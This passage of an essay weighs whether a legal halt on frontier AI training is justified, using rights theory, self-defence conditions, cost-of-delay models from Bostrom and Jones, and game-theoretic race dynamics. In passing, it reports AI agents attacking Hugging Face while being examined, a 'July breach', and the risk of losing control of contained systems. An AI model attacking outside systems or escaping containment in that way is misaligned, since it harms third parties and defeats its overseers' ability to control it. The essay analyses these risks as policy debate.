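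Driving and risking human extinction differ in more than the size of the risk. Drivers mostly share the danger they create, follow public rules and, in many countries, carry insurance. After a fatal crash, other people are still alive to compensate the families, rebuild the junction or ban the car. These differences justify a stricter limit on extinction risk, but they do not determine a specific number.

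Russell also doesn't need an exact threshold to object to a very high risk. A 10 per cent chance of extinction would exceed any sensible threshold. But if the chance may be one in a million, Holm's problem matters a great deal, because people who accept a right against risk could still disagree about whether AI violates it.

### Whether the gamble could be justified to each person

Contractualism, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon made prominent, is another way to avoid paralysis without simply adding up harms and benefits. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* describes it as the view that morality is about what we can justify to the people our actions affect. Contractualists compare individuals' complaints and usually decide by the strongest one. They disagree about whether to compare people's prospects before anyone knows what will happen (*ex ante*) or the outcomes people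 may end up with (*ex post*).

Suppose a company can train a system that will either kill everyone at once or give everyone ten extra years of healthy life. If the chance of disaster is *p* and a person would otherwise live *R* more years, her average gain is:

10(1 − *p*) − *Rp*

| Years she would otherwise live | Average gain at 1% risk | Average gain at 25% risk | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
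| 5 | 9.85 years | 6.25 years | 67% |
| 40 | 9.5 years | −2.5 years | 20% |
| 70 | 9.2 years | −10 years | 12.5% |

At a risk of 1 per cent, everyone's prospects improve, so the *ex ante* view permits the gamble. At 25 per cent, a child with 70 years ahead of her loses ten years on average, while an old man gains about six. Her complaint is stronger than his, so the *ex ante* view forbids the gamble.

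The *ex post* view is based on what people might actually suffer. If all goes well, nobody gains more than ten years, but if it goes badly, the child loses 70. Comparing these amounts directly would rule out the gamble however small the risk. It would also rule out driving and flying, so it again leads to paralysis.

Some contractualists therefore discount each complaint by the chance that anyone at all will have it. In the case above, a 1 per cent risk reduces the child's complaint to 0.7 years, against a benefit of 9.9 years, so the gamble may go ahead. If each person instead has a separate 1 per cent chance of dying, about 80 million people will almost certainly die. The complaint of a child among them then counts for nearly the full 70 years, so the gamble is forbidden.

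This version permits a 1 per cent chance of extinction but forbids a scattered risk that leaves 99 per cent of people alive. Many readers will think this is the wrong way round. It happens because the method assesses individuals one at a time and so leaves out the loss of humanity itself. Adding up individual rights to life leaves it out too.

The *ex ante* view has its own problem. If officials chose a few people by lottery for lethal medical experiments that would save many others, everyone's prospects before the draw might improve, yet most people would condemn the scheme. Good average prospects don't seem to be enough without something else, such as actual consent or a limit on what anyone may do to another person.

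A much larger benefit could justify a much larger risk. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that artificial general intelligence is the only plausible way to keep everyone now alive from dying. He would rather develop it at a substantial risk of extinction than stop AI entirely. By the calculation above, even the child could accept a 93 per cent chance of extinction if success brought 1,000 extra years of life.

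Decker may accept such odds for himself, but going ahead would also impose them on people who would rather have an ordinary life. The calculation also treats an unproven promise as certain. Most importantly, it compares going ahead now with never going ahead, while Russell's halt would end once developers had shown that their systems were safe. The child might still get her extra years later, with much less danger. An 85-year-old might not live that long, so he has a real complaint against the delay.

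### The conditions for stopping someone

A halt imposed by law, like self-defence, imposes losses on some people to protect others, though it is not self-defence in the legal sense. Philosophers generally say that defensive action is permissible only if the threat is real, the action is necessary and proportionate, and it is aimed only at people who have made themselves liable to it. Each of these conditions can also be used to assess a halt.

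#### A real threat

If a robber points a toy gun at a shopkeeper, the shopkeeper is not actually in danger but has good reason to believe he is. Most people would excuse him for defending himself, and many would say he was right to. Laws against risk always rely on this kind of evidence. The police may stop a drunk driver without proving that he would have hit someone, because drunk drivers as a group cause many deaths.

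Governments have no such record for AI takeovers, so the case for a halt depends on how AI works, on incidents such as the July breach, and on expert opinion. These grounds are enough to justify an inquiry and a demand for evidence, but whether they justify a halt depends mainly on who bears the burden of proof. A sceptic who thinks the danger is science fiction will reject a halt because she disputes the facts, and a theory of rights cannot settle that dispute.

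Some of the companies' own statements weaken their position. An executive who publicly gives AI a one in four chance of going very badly has little reason to object when a government treats the threat as real. He could answer that he meant the industry as a whole and that his own careful company makes disaster less likely. That is possible, but then he should be able to show regulators why.

#### Necessity

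A halt is necessary only if no milder measure would reduce the danger enough. The main alternatives are liability, limits on use and licensing.

Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause. It interferes little with research and rewards developers who take care. But it works badly for the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it owns. If a company is worth $1 trillion and a disaster would cost $100 trillion, its owners can lose only 1 per cent of that. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a partial remedy in 2024. When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been an uninsurable catastrophe, a court could add punitive damages for the larger risk. This could make companies much more careful, but only if small accidents happen before a catastrophe and courts recognize the larger risk.

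Limits on use forbid dangerous applications, such as letting an AI system launch nuclear weapons, but leave developers free to train new models. They work well when the danger comes from what a customer does, but they would not have prevented the July breach, which involved no customer.

Licensing can cover training as well, and a regulator can match the requirements to the danger. Small models might need no licence, larger ones might need outside inspection, and the most capable might need a full safety case. Licensing is the most serious alternative to a halt because it restricts only those who can't meet the standard, but it may still amount to a halt for the most capable systems.

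A milder measure is a real alternative to a halt only if it would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A burglar might leave if the householder asked politely, but the law does not require her to rely on that. Under the necessity test, a halt should cover only the systems that other rules can't make safe, and it should end as soon as a milder rule would be enough. A halt that had no effect would fail the test, as would a halt on all AI research, since a program that recognises tumours in X-rays poses no threat to humanity.

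#### Proportionality

Nozick expresses the limit on self-defence as *f*(*H*) + *r* × *H*, where *H* is the harm the attacker threatens, *f*(*H*) is an amount at least as large as that harm, and *r* is the attacker's responsibility, from 0 to 1. A defender may therefore do more harm to a guilty attacker than to an innocent one, but she must not use more force than she needs.

The formula gives almost no guidance when the threatened harm is extinction, because nearly any measure would be proportionate to it. It makes more sense to compare the burdens of a halt with how much it would reduce the risk, and to count separately the burdens on people who threaten nobody.

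Halting a technology also restricts freedom of research. This freedom matters because scientists need to choose their own questions and publish what they find, and governments have often suppressed unwelcome results in the name of safety. But it has never included a right to experiment on people without their consent. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, written after the trial of Nazi doctors, requires voluntary consent for human experiments. A medical researcher normally needs an ethics committee's approval before giving an untested drug to even one volunteer, so it would be strange if a company could run an experiment that endangered everyone without anyone's approval.

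A halt on the largest training runs would still let researchers study theory, train small models and examine existing ones. Some safety research would suffer, since certain problems may appear only in more capable systems. A government could reduce this loss by allowing supervised experiments in secure laboratories, though each exception would bring back some of the danger.

Sick people have a stronger objection to a halt. Druzin and colleagues note that UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI encourages states to use AI to protect the right to life, including against outbreaks of disease. They add that human rights law permits the use of AI and may sometimes favour it. The right to life therefore supports a halt but also gives governments a reason to want what AI could discover.

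A halt could keep patients from getting cures, but a rescue doesn't justify every risk to other people. An ambulance may go through a red light, because the risk to other drivers is small and a life is at stake, but it may not drive through a crowd. Likewise, sick people can fairly ask everyone to bear the danger from AI only if it is small. Some defenders of a halt would make a weaker argument, that the state must not kill patients but need not give them every possible cure. But a government that stops a rescuer from throwing a rope to a drowning man does more than fail to help him, and a halt could likewise block cures that others are trying to develop.

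Courts have sometimes refused patients access to a treatment even when it endangered only them. In 2007 an American appeals court ruled that terminally ill patients had no constitutional right to drugs that had not completed government testing. People can reasonably think the ruling too harsh, since the patients had agreed to the risk. That objection does not apply to frontier AI, because it puts people at risk who have not agreed to it.

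The claims of the sick affect what kind of halt is proportionate. Specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can help researchers find drugs but cannot run a company or break into a computer. A halt that allowed such systems would take much less from patients than one that banned them. Patients would still lose something, and that loss counts among the harms of a halt.

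#### Liability of those who would have to stop

People usually become liable to defensive action by being responsible for a threat. Frontier developers chose their work, know about the danger and could stop. *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports Russell's belief that every chief executive would like to disarm but that investors would remove any who did so alone. This pressure may partly excuse the executives, but it does not entitle them to continue. In Nozick's formula, the term *f*(*H*) remains when responsibility is zero, so people may stop even a blameless attacker. The pressure from investors also gives executives a reason to welcome a law that binds their rivals.

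A careful company may object that it should not suffer because others are reckless. It is like a driver with epilepsy who is barred from driving but would never have had an accident. If regulators can't tell the careful company from the reckless ones, they may have to stop them all for the time being. They should then give the careful company a quick way to prove its case. Stopping a careful company is easier to accept than punishing it, because regulators can stop it without accusing anyone of a crime.

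A halt would also bring losses to people who pose no threat, such as cleaners at a data centre, start-ups that depend on the next model, and academics whose computers are too weak to train one. Because they are bystanders, the government should avoid harming them where it can and help those it does harm.

### Why private people may not enforce a halt

Nozick's theory could lead someone to conclude that anyone may use force to stop developers who might kill everyone. He says that any individual, acting in self-defence, may stop a person who punishes others by a very unreliable method. He also thinks that a protection agency has only the rights its members transfer to it. If a government's power to stop developers came from individuals in this way, individuals would seem to have held it first.

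But Nozick is describing a society with no government. His argument also counts against the attacker, who would be using an unreliable method too. She would decide by herself how dangerous the company is, who is responsible and how much force to use, with no hearing and no appeal. If she were wrong, she would have killed innocent people. Others may stop her for the same reason they may stop a man who identifies criminals by reading tea leaves, Nozick's own example of an unreliable procedure.

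Adding up expected lives would give a very different answer. Suppose she believes that burning down a data centre would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that would save 8,000 lives on average, which might seem to justify killing a few guards. But she has no way to check her figure, and the fire might raise the risk instead, for example by driving the work into secret laboratories or discrediting others who argue for a halt. People could justify almost any crime by multiplying a small invented probability by billions of lives. Hansson's manager could refuse to sacrifice the repairman even though he had much better numbers.

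Private violence also fails the conditions for defensive action. It isn't necessary while people can vote, sue, protest, report wrongdoing or refuse to do the work. It would harm guards, cleaners and junior engineers, who are not responsible for the company's decisions. It would be unlikely to stop the threat for long, since other companies would continue and the damaged one could rebuild. These objections still hold if a government fails to act. Its failure gives citizens a reason to put more pressure on it, but doesn't make a lone attacker's judgement more reliable.

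Unlike private force, public authority can also settle which companies may continue when all of them together create too much risk. Suppose there are ten companies and the risk from any five would be acceptable. Nozick says that in a society without a state, no person or group is entitled to choose the five for everyone else. A legislature can set the overall limit, and a regulator can divide it among the companies by published criteria or by auction. A company that thinks the decision unfair can go to court.

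## What a halt would cost

A law that stopped the training of new frontier models would also delay whatever good those models might do. Some critics think the harm from this delay outweighs the danger. About 60 million people already die every year, and a sufficiently capable AI might save many of them.

### Andreessen's charge and Russell's prize

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and the founder of Netscape, wrote in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder" (Fortune, 2023). His examples, quoted in TechRadar, are deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. He also thought medicine was in the "stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together, according to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023).

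A critic in Fortune (2023) replied to Andreessen by asking about the lives AI might end, and whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine. "Murder" is also the wrong word for deaths caused by delay. People may die because a regulator holds back an untested drug, but she isn't trying to kill anyone. Still, Andreessen is right that delay can harm people, and they are easy to overlook because nobody can identify them.

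Russell agrees that the benefits of general-purpose AI could be immense. In his 2023 testimony, he said it could give everyone on earth a respectable standard of living. That would take roughly a tenfold rise in world output. He put the present value of that rise at about $14 quadrillion, and a year later he gave a minimum of $15 quadrillion. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a one-year delay would reduce the $14 quadrillion by about $670 trillion, nearly six times current annual world output.

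A halt would not have to give up all of AI's benefits. In his 2024 talk, Russell said that tightly constrained AI could still provide safer cars and better medicines. A halt would therefore give up only what frontier AI would achieve beyond what people could achieve without it.

### A break-even example

The 60 million people who die each year are about 0.75 per cent of the world's 8 billion. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent a fraction *f* of these deaths. Postponing it by a year then costs *f* × 60 million lives. If the delay also cuts the chance of extinction by *d*, it saves *d* × 8 billion lives on average. Counting all present lives equally, the delay is worthwhile if:

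*d* > *f* × 0.75 percentage points

If AI would prevent every death, a year's delay must cut the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points to save lives on balance, for instance from 10 per cent to below 9.25 per cent. The threshold falls to 0.075 points if AI would prevent a tenth of deaths.

A year's delay in AI delays the cures it finds by a year, however long drug trials take. If cures reach patients ten years after the AI that finds them, the delay means they arrive after eleven, and a year's worth of patients die waiting. But *f* is smaller if ordinary research or specialised systems would have found the same cures anyway.

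The longer a halt lasts, the more of AI's benefits people forgo. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that might last for decades. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI. Their treaty would forbid new training runs above 10^24 operations but let people keep using today's safe applications. They admit that it would forgo some beneficial AI, but they call even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable. If only present lives count, removing a 10 per cent risk would justify a halt of about 13 years if AI would prevent all deaths, or about 53 years if it would prevent a quarter of them.

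These results change if we count years of life instead of deaths. Many of the people who die in a given year are old or ill. Suppose that AI would give each of them ten more years, while extinction would take 40 years from the average person. Each death from delay then counts for a quarter as much as a death from extinction, so a year's delay needs to remove only a quarter as much risk to be justified. But if AI stopped ageing, both groups would lose centuries, and the original figure would be about right.

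Counting future generations makes a much larger difference. About 130 million babies are born each year. If births would otherwise continue at that rate for a million years, extinction would prevent about 130 trillion lives. The table gives the reduction in extinction risk that would justify a one-year delay.

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Counting present lives | Counting years (10 against 40) | Counting future lives too |
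|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 130 | 1 in 530 | 1 in 2 million |
| 50% | 1 in 270 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 4 million |
| 10% | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 5,300 | 1 in 22 million |
| 1% | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 53,000 | 1 in 220 million |

Someone who values future lives as much as present ones should accept a halt even for a tiny gain in safety, at least if nothing else threatens humanity in the meantime, but someone who counts only present lives may reject even a short halt. For example, if she thinks AI has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing extinction and otherwise expects it to end nearly all deaths, she should expect more deaths from a year's delay than from the risk of extinction.

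### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation might kill him at once, but without it he will die soon anyway. Bostrom rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because a man who puts down the revolver is safe, while people who go without superintelligence will still die, most of them within a few decades.

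He considers only the interests of people now alive, and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, whose yearly risk of death is so low that the average person would live about 1,400 more years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. When the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching raises life expectancy if the chance of failure *x* satisfies:

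(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

That is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure is less alarming than it looks, because nobody has to choose between now and never. Bostrom therefore adds the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Let *p*₀ be the risk today and *r* the rate at which it falls. People die at a yearly rate of *m*₀ = 1/40 before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The best time to wait is:

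*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
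| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The waits are longest when safety research moves at a moderate pace. They are shorter when it goes quickly, because the work is soon finished, and often when it goes very slowly, because waiting achieves little.

The formula also implies that people should launch as soon as the risk is at or below (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), however high it started. That threshold is nearly 19 per cent if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, and about 3.4 per cent if it halves each year. Russell would find either figure outrageous. But his own standard would be very bad for people now alive, because reducing a risk of 20 per cent to one in a million would take almost 18 years if the risk halved every year, and 116 years if it fell by 10 per cent a year.

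One of Bostrom's simplifications overstates the harm of waiting. A constant death rate of 1/40 gives the right average lifespan, but it also implies 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Most people alive today are young enough to have decades left. With the actual rate of about 0.75 per cent, people following the same formula would launch at a risk of about 6 per cent rather than 19. If the risk started at 20 per cent and fell by a tenth each year, they would wait roughly a decade instead of eight months.

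Bostrom tests several other assumptions, which matter less. With an initial risk of 50 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait was 9.4 years. If people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, the wait becomes 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait drops to 6.7 years. If extra years are also worth less to people who already have many, it rises to 8.4 years.

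The best launch date also differs between people. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so a policy that gives them priority would launch earlier. Someone who thinks a life is complete at about 70 would wait longer. Bostrom doubts that view, partly because a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over found that more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

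The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for acceleration and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. It covers only how long people should wait if they care just about those already alive, and he leaves future generations for another paper. In 2003 he argued that even very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they made extinction less likely.

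### Jones on growth and survival

Andreessen and Bostrom emphasise the lives AI could save, but companies also promise great wealth. In *The AI Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper published in a journal in 2024, the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much danger that wealth would justify.

In his simpler model, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by *g* and has a probability *δ* of ending humanity. As people become richer, they have more to lose by dying and gain less from another increase in income. They should stop using AI when their consumption reaches a level *c*\* at which:

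*v*(*c*\*) = *g*/*δ*

Here *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and annual consumption per person at $40,000, so *v* is now about 6. Suppose AI makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year (*g*), with a 1 per cent annual chance of extinction (*δ*). Then *g*/*δ* is 10, and people should carry on with AI until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

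How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with a number called *γ*. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. If *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so no amount of wealth can raise well-being above a certain limit.

| *γ* | Years of using AI | Final consumption | Total chance of extinction |
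|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, *g*/*δ* is 5. That is already below 6, so people should stop at once in all three cases. Jones says he made up both risk figures. His aim is to find out which assumptions matter, not to calculate the right policy.

His second model has a single risk of extinction, which people face when they adopt AI. The highest risk worth taking is:

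*δ*\* = 1 − *U*(without AI)/*U*(with AI)

*U* is the total well-being of everyone, now and in the future, with later years counting for less. Jones compares AI that raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent with AI that immediately makes consumption infinite. He then supposes that AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
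|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, wealth alone justifies very little risk. Even infinite consumption would not be worth a 10 per cent chance of extinction, the lowest of the estimates that Russell attributes to company heads. Longer lives would be worth that risk, because they add years of life, which is what extinction takes away. The case for hurrying therefore depends much more on cures than on the quadrillions in wealth that Russell cites.

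People will also disagree about the gamble because their incomes differ. By Jones's reasoning, poor people should be more willing to take it than rich people, who already live well and so gain less from extra consumption.

In this model, with infinite consumption and a *γ* of 2, discounting later years less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI doesn't lengthen lives. If it does, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because all later generations would live longer too. Counting future people made a halt easier to justify in the break-even example, but here it can do the opposite because Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it. A temporary halt would deprive the people who live during it of longer lives, but later generations could still have them.

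Jones acknowledges that safety research might make it best to wait. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding pauses to the model. According to an August 2025 correction, an error in the code had produced some wrong answers, and in certain cases the best choice is to pause after all.

### The value of waiting

Defenders of a halt can reply that a halt, unlike extinction, can be reversed next year if it turns out to be unnecessary. When a mistake would be permanent, it can make sense to wait for more information even if going ahead looks better on average today. Jones cites a paper by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that it may be best to delay a transformative technology if some of its harms are irreversible.

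Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the present path leads to a system that kills everyone, and an 80 per cent chance that it leads to one that ends all ordinary deaths. Developers can launch now or first study the problem for five years, during which 3.75 per cent of people die. If they discover that the path is deadly, they switch to a safe one that takes another twenty years, during which a further 15 per cent die. If they discover nothing, they launch after the five years.

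| Choice | Average share of people now alive who die |
|---|---|
| Launch now | 20% |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 23% |
| Wait, with an even chance of detecting a deadly path | 15% |
| Wait, and be certain to detect a deadly path | 7% |

Waiting is worse than launching if nobody learns anything, but much better if the research is informative. This example therefore gives little support for a halt that only closes laboratories, but considerably more for one that funds work on interpretability, better tests and other ways of building AI.

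The reply from irreversibility also has a limit. A halt is reversible for humanity but not for a patient who dies during it.

In another of his models, Bostrom lets developers test the system while they wait. The tests are weak, since a system with a 20 per cent chance of causing catastrophe passes four times out of five, but they still help. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and cuts the risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent, because good results make further delay less worthwhile.

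Bostrom and Russell disagree most sharply about when to wait. Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. In his main scenarios, the risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for the first few months, at 25 per cent for about another year, and more slowly afterwards. His policy, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is therefore to develop artificial general intelligence quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it.

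These rates are assumptions. The policy also depends on developers being able to contain a dangerous system while they examine it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during this kind of examination, and they were much weaker than the systems Bostrom has in mind. If containment fails, developers face the most danger during the period when they can learn the most. Russell's barrier would come earlier, when researchers would know less about the final system but could survive a mistake.

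### A halt that never ends

Although a halt can be reversed, Bostrom warns that a short moratorium could gradually become permanent, perhaps without anyone deciding that it should. Governments might find a reason to wait whenever the agreed date for ending it arrives. Most of the officials in charge would be neither very old nor very ill, so they would have little personal reason to hurry, and the same would be true of their successors.

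On Bostrom's assumptions, the average living person would lose 1,360 of the 1,400 years she might have had with successful AI if a halt became permanent, almost as many as she would lose to extinction. If a halt has a one in ten chance of becoming permanent, it must cut the risk of extinction by nearly 10 percentage points to make up for that chance alone. If successful AI would add only 20 years to the 40 she already expects, a cut of about 3.3 points would be enough.

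The difference between a permanent halt and extinction is much larger for anyone who cares about future generations. Under a halt, people would go on being born and living roughly as they do now, and they could decide to lift it after a century, but neither would be possible after extinction.

Past halts in research have varied widely in length. Biologists resumed most of their work on recombinant DNA within months, but the American ban on human trials of strep A vaccines lasted for decades.

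The wording of a halt affects which of these it resembles. Russell's halt has a stated end, but his limit of one in 100 million a year, taken literally, could make it a permanent ban. A government could reduce this risk by publishing a test that researchers might be able to pass, funding work on safer designs and requiring its legislature to renew the halt every few years. But renewal votes would make it easier for companies to lobby for an early end.

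Apart from permanence, and leaving aside rivals who carry on, Bostrom lists many other ways in which a pause could backfire:

- It comes too early, achieves nothing visible and makes people unwilling to pause later, when it would help.
- An exemption for national security moves the work into the military, where fewer outsiders can examine it.
- Governments build a strong apparatus to enforce it, which they can then use to control people in other ways.
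- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so that AI leaps ahead when the pause ends and people have had no time to adapt.

The risk of a sudden leap is a reason to restrict chips and some research as well as training, as Scher and colleagues propose. These restrictions would reduce that risk, but they would also make the halt cost more and require more control.

Advanced AI might also help to prevent catastrophes unrelated to AI. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord guessed that engineered pandemics have a one in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the next century, or about one in 3,000 a year. If AI would remove that danger completely, a year's delay would have to cut the risk from AI by about one in 3,000 to compensate. This condition is far stricter than the one in 2 million in the table above, and it applies even to people who care mostly about future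 generations.

But AI may also make engineered pandemics more likely by helping people design and produce dangerous viruses. If so, a halt would reduce this danger in the short term, even if a well-controlled superintelligence would reduce it more later. Scher and colleagues count protection against misuse among the benefits of their treaty. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so neither supporters nor opponents of a halt can simply assume that the risk of other catastrophes strengthens their case.

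### Whether these sums matter to a case based on rights

Bostrom's comparison with surgery leaves out consent. A patient decides whether to have an operation, and a surgeon who forced it on him would wrong him even if it raised his life expectancy. Superintelligence would expose all eight billion people to the risk, including those who refused. So even if the average person would gain from the gamble, it doesn't follow that a company may take it on everyone's behalf.

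Jones's totals also leave out differences that matter to a theory of rights. He points out that his model treats the death of 10 per cent of the population as equal to a 10 per cent chance of extinction. People who think extinction is worse would accept less risk than his tables suggest. His totals would also be the same if all the gains went to people who chose to take the risk and much of the danger fell on people who did not.

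A defender of rights still can't ignore the losses a halt would cause. Almost nobody would insist on a year's halt if it were certain to result in 60 million deaths and removed only a one in a billion chance of extinction. Whether the rights discussed earlier justify a halt also depends on these losses, because a halt must be proportionate and good enough reasons can override a right against risk. Estimating the losses and benefits helps to settle whether a halt passes those tests, but isn't enough by itself, since a benefit to one person does not automatically entitle anyone to endanger another.

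Russell prefers a limit on risk that stays the same however large the benefits are. He told PC Gamer that AI should pose no more risk than asteroids and similar background dangers. An asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the earth roughly once in 100 million years, which matches the limit he has suggested elsewhere. In Jones's second model, by contrast, the acceptable risk ranges from 1.9 to 95 per cent, depending on AI's benefits and how people value them.

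Some of Russell's own comparisons weaken the case for a completely fixed limit on risk. The FDA weighs a medicine's benefits against its risks, so regulators who treated AI like medicine would have to weigh its benefits too. But the FDA has evidence from trials that a medicine works, while AI companies want regulators to count cures that nobody has discovered yet. If regulators allowed more risk whenever a company predicted greater benefits, companies would have a reason to exaggerate.

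## Whether a halt can hold

Even a worthwhile halt would achieve little if some developers ignored it. Amodei gave this as one of his reasons for building a technology he considers dangerous. He wrote in September 2026 that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

### The race objection

The general form of his argument is:

1. If a careful developer stops, its rivals will continue.
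2. At least one of those rivals is less careful.
3. Dangerous AI will therefore arrive anyway, and the people most likely to make it safe will have no part in building it.

This does not make anyone's systems safer or give a company permission to endanger people. But a halt that has no effect fails the test of necessity, so its supporters need to explain how it could also bind developers who are less conscientious.

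Both of the argument's assumptions are open to question. Every company can believe it is the careful one, so all of them can use the argument to keep going. The rivals' speed isn't fixed either. thezvi argues that Anthropic induces others to race by racing to superintelligence itself. If so, a company that stopped would take some pressure off its rivals, though probably not enough to make them stop.

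The argument also holds only if the danger is neither very small nor overwhelming. If the danger is very small, nobody needs a halt. If everyone who builds superintelligence with present methods will lose control of it, a careful developer gains nothing by building it first. The argument is strongest if a careful developer would probably keep control and a careless one would probably lose it.

### Two kinds of race

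Suppose two companies, A and B, must each decide whether to stop or race. The tables below score each outcome from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's score first.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each company most wants to race while the other stops:

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever company B does, company A scores one point more by racing than by stopping. The same is true of B, so both race and score 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had stopped. Promises to stop don't change this, because each company gains by breaking them. A penalty of more than one point for racing would make stopping the better choice for both.

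In an assurance game, each company most wants both of them to stop:

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now does better by matching B's choice, whether B stops or races. The companies may still race, but only because they don't trust each other. If we treat the scores as amounts, A should stop whenever it thinks B is more likely than not to stop. Good inspections might be enough to persuade A that B will.

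Trust becomes harder to establish as the number of companies grows. If a company has five rivals, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of stopping, the chance that all five will stop is only 59 per cent. If each has an 80 per cent chance, the figure falls to 33 per cent.

### Which game the companies are playing

The same two companies can be in either game, depending on how dangerous their leaders think AI is and how much they care about other people. Suppose a chief executive values winning the race at 100 and a joint halt, with the benefits shared later, at 60. If he values a catastrophe at zero, he prefers to race alone as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 40 per cent. If he values it at minus 1,000, because he also cares about everyone else, he prefers a joint halt once the chance exceeds about 3.6 per cent. Two executives who both put the risk at 10 per cent could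 therefore disagree about whether to halt.

Anthropic's policy has moved towards racing when others race. In 2023 the company promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, but it dropped that promise when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company would behave this way in either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, since nobody wants to stop alone in either.

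Several company leaders describe an assurance game. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. Amodei said there that he was confident he and Hassabis could work something out if the race were only between them. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI has called for common standards so that careful companies do not fall behind faster ones.

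Such statements are weak evidence, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would make them too, in the hope of persuading its rivals to stop. The economist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that the problem remains even in some assurance games. In the second table, a company that intends to race still scores more if the other stops, so it too has a reason to promise to stop.

Actions that put a company at a disadvantage are better evidence. OpenAI says that its September pause hurt its competitive position. In November, Anthropic put off training its next model for at least six weeks. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called that delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But both delays were short, and each company could end its own whenever it liked. Google released four versions of its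 Gemini 4 model between mid-October and 18 November.

The leaders of the most worried companies are therefore probably in something close to an assurance game. That isn't enough for a halt to hold, because if a single important rival prefers to race whatever the others do, the others will expect it to race and will race too. A halt would need penalties for that rival as well as inspections to reassure the others.

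### If the United States stopped alone

Governments face the same choice, and most American critics of a halt worry about China. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. They expect the next developer to catch up in perhaps a couple of years if both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere.

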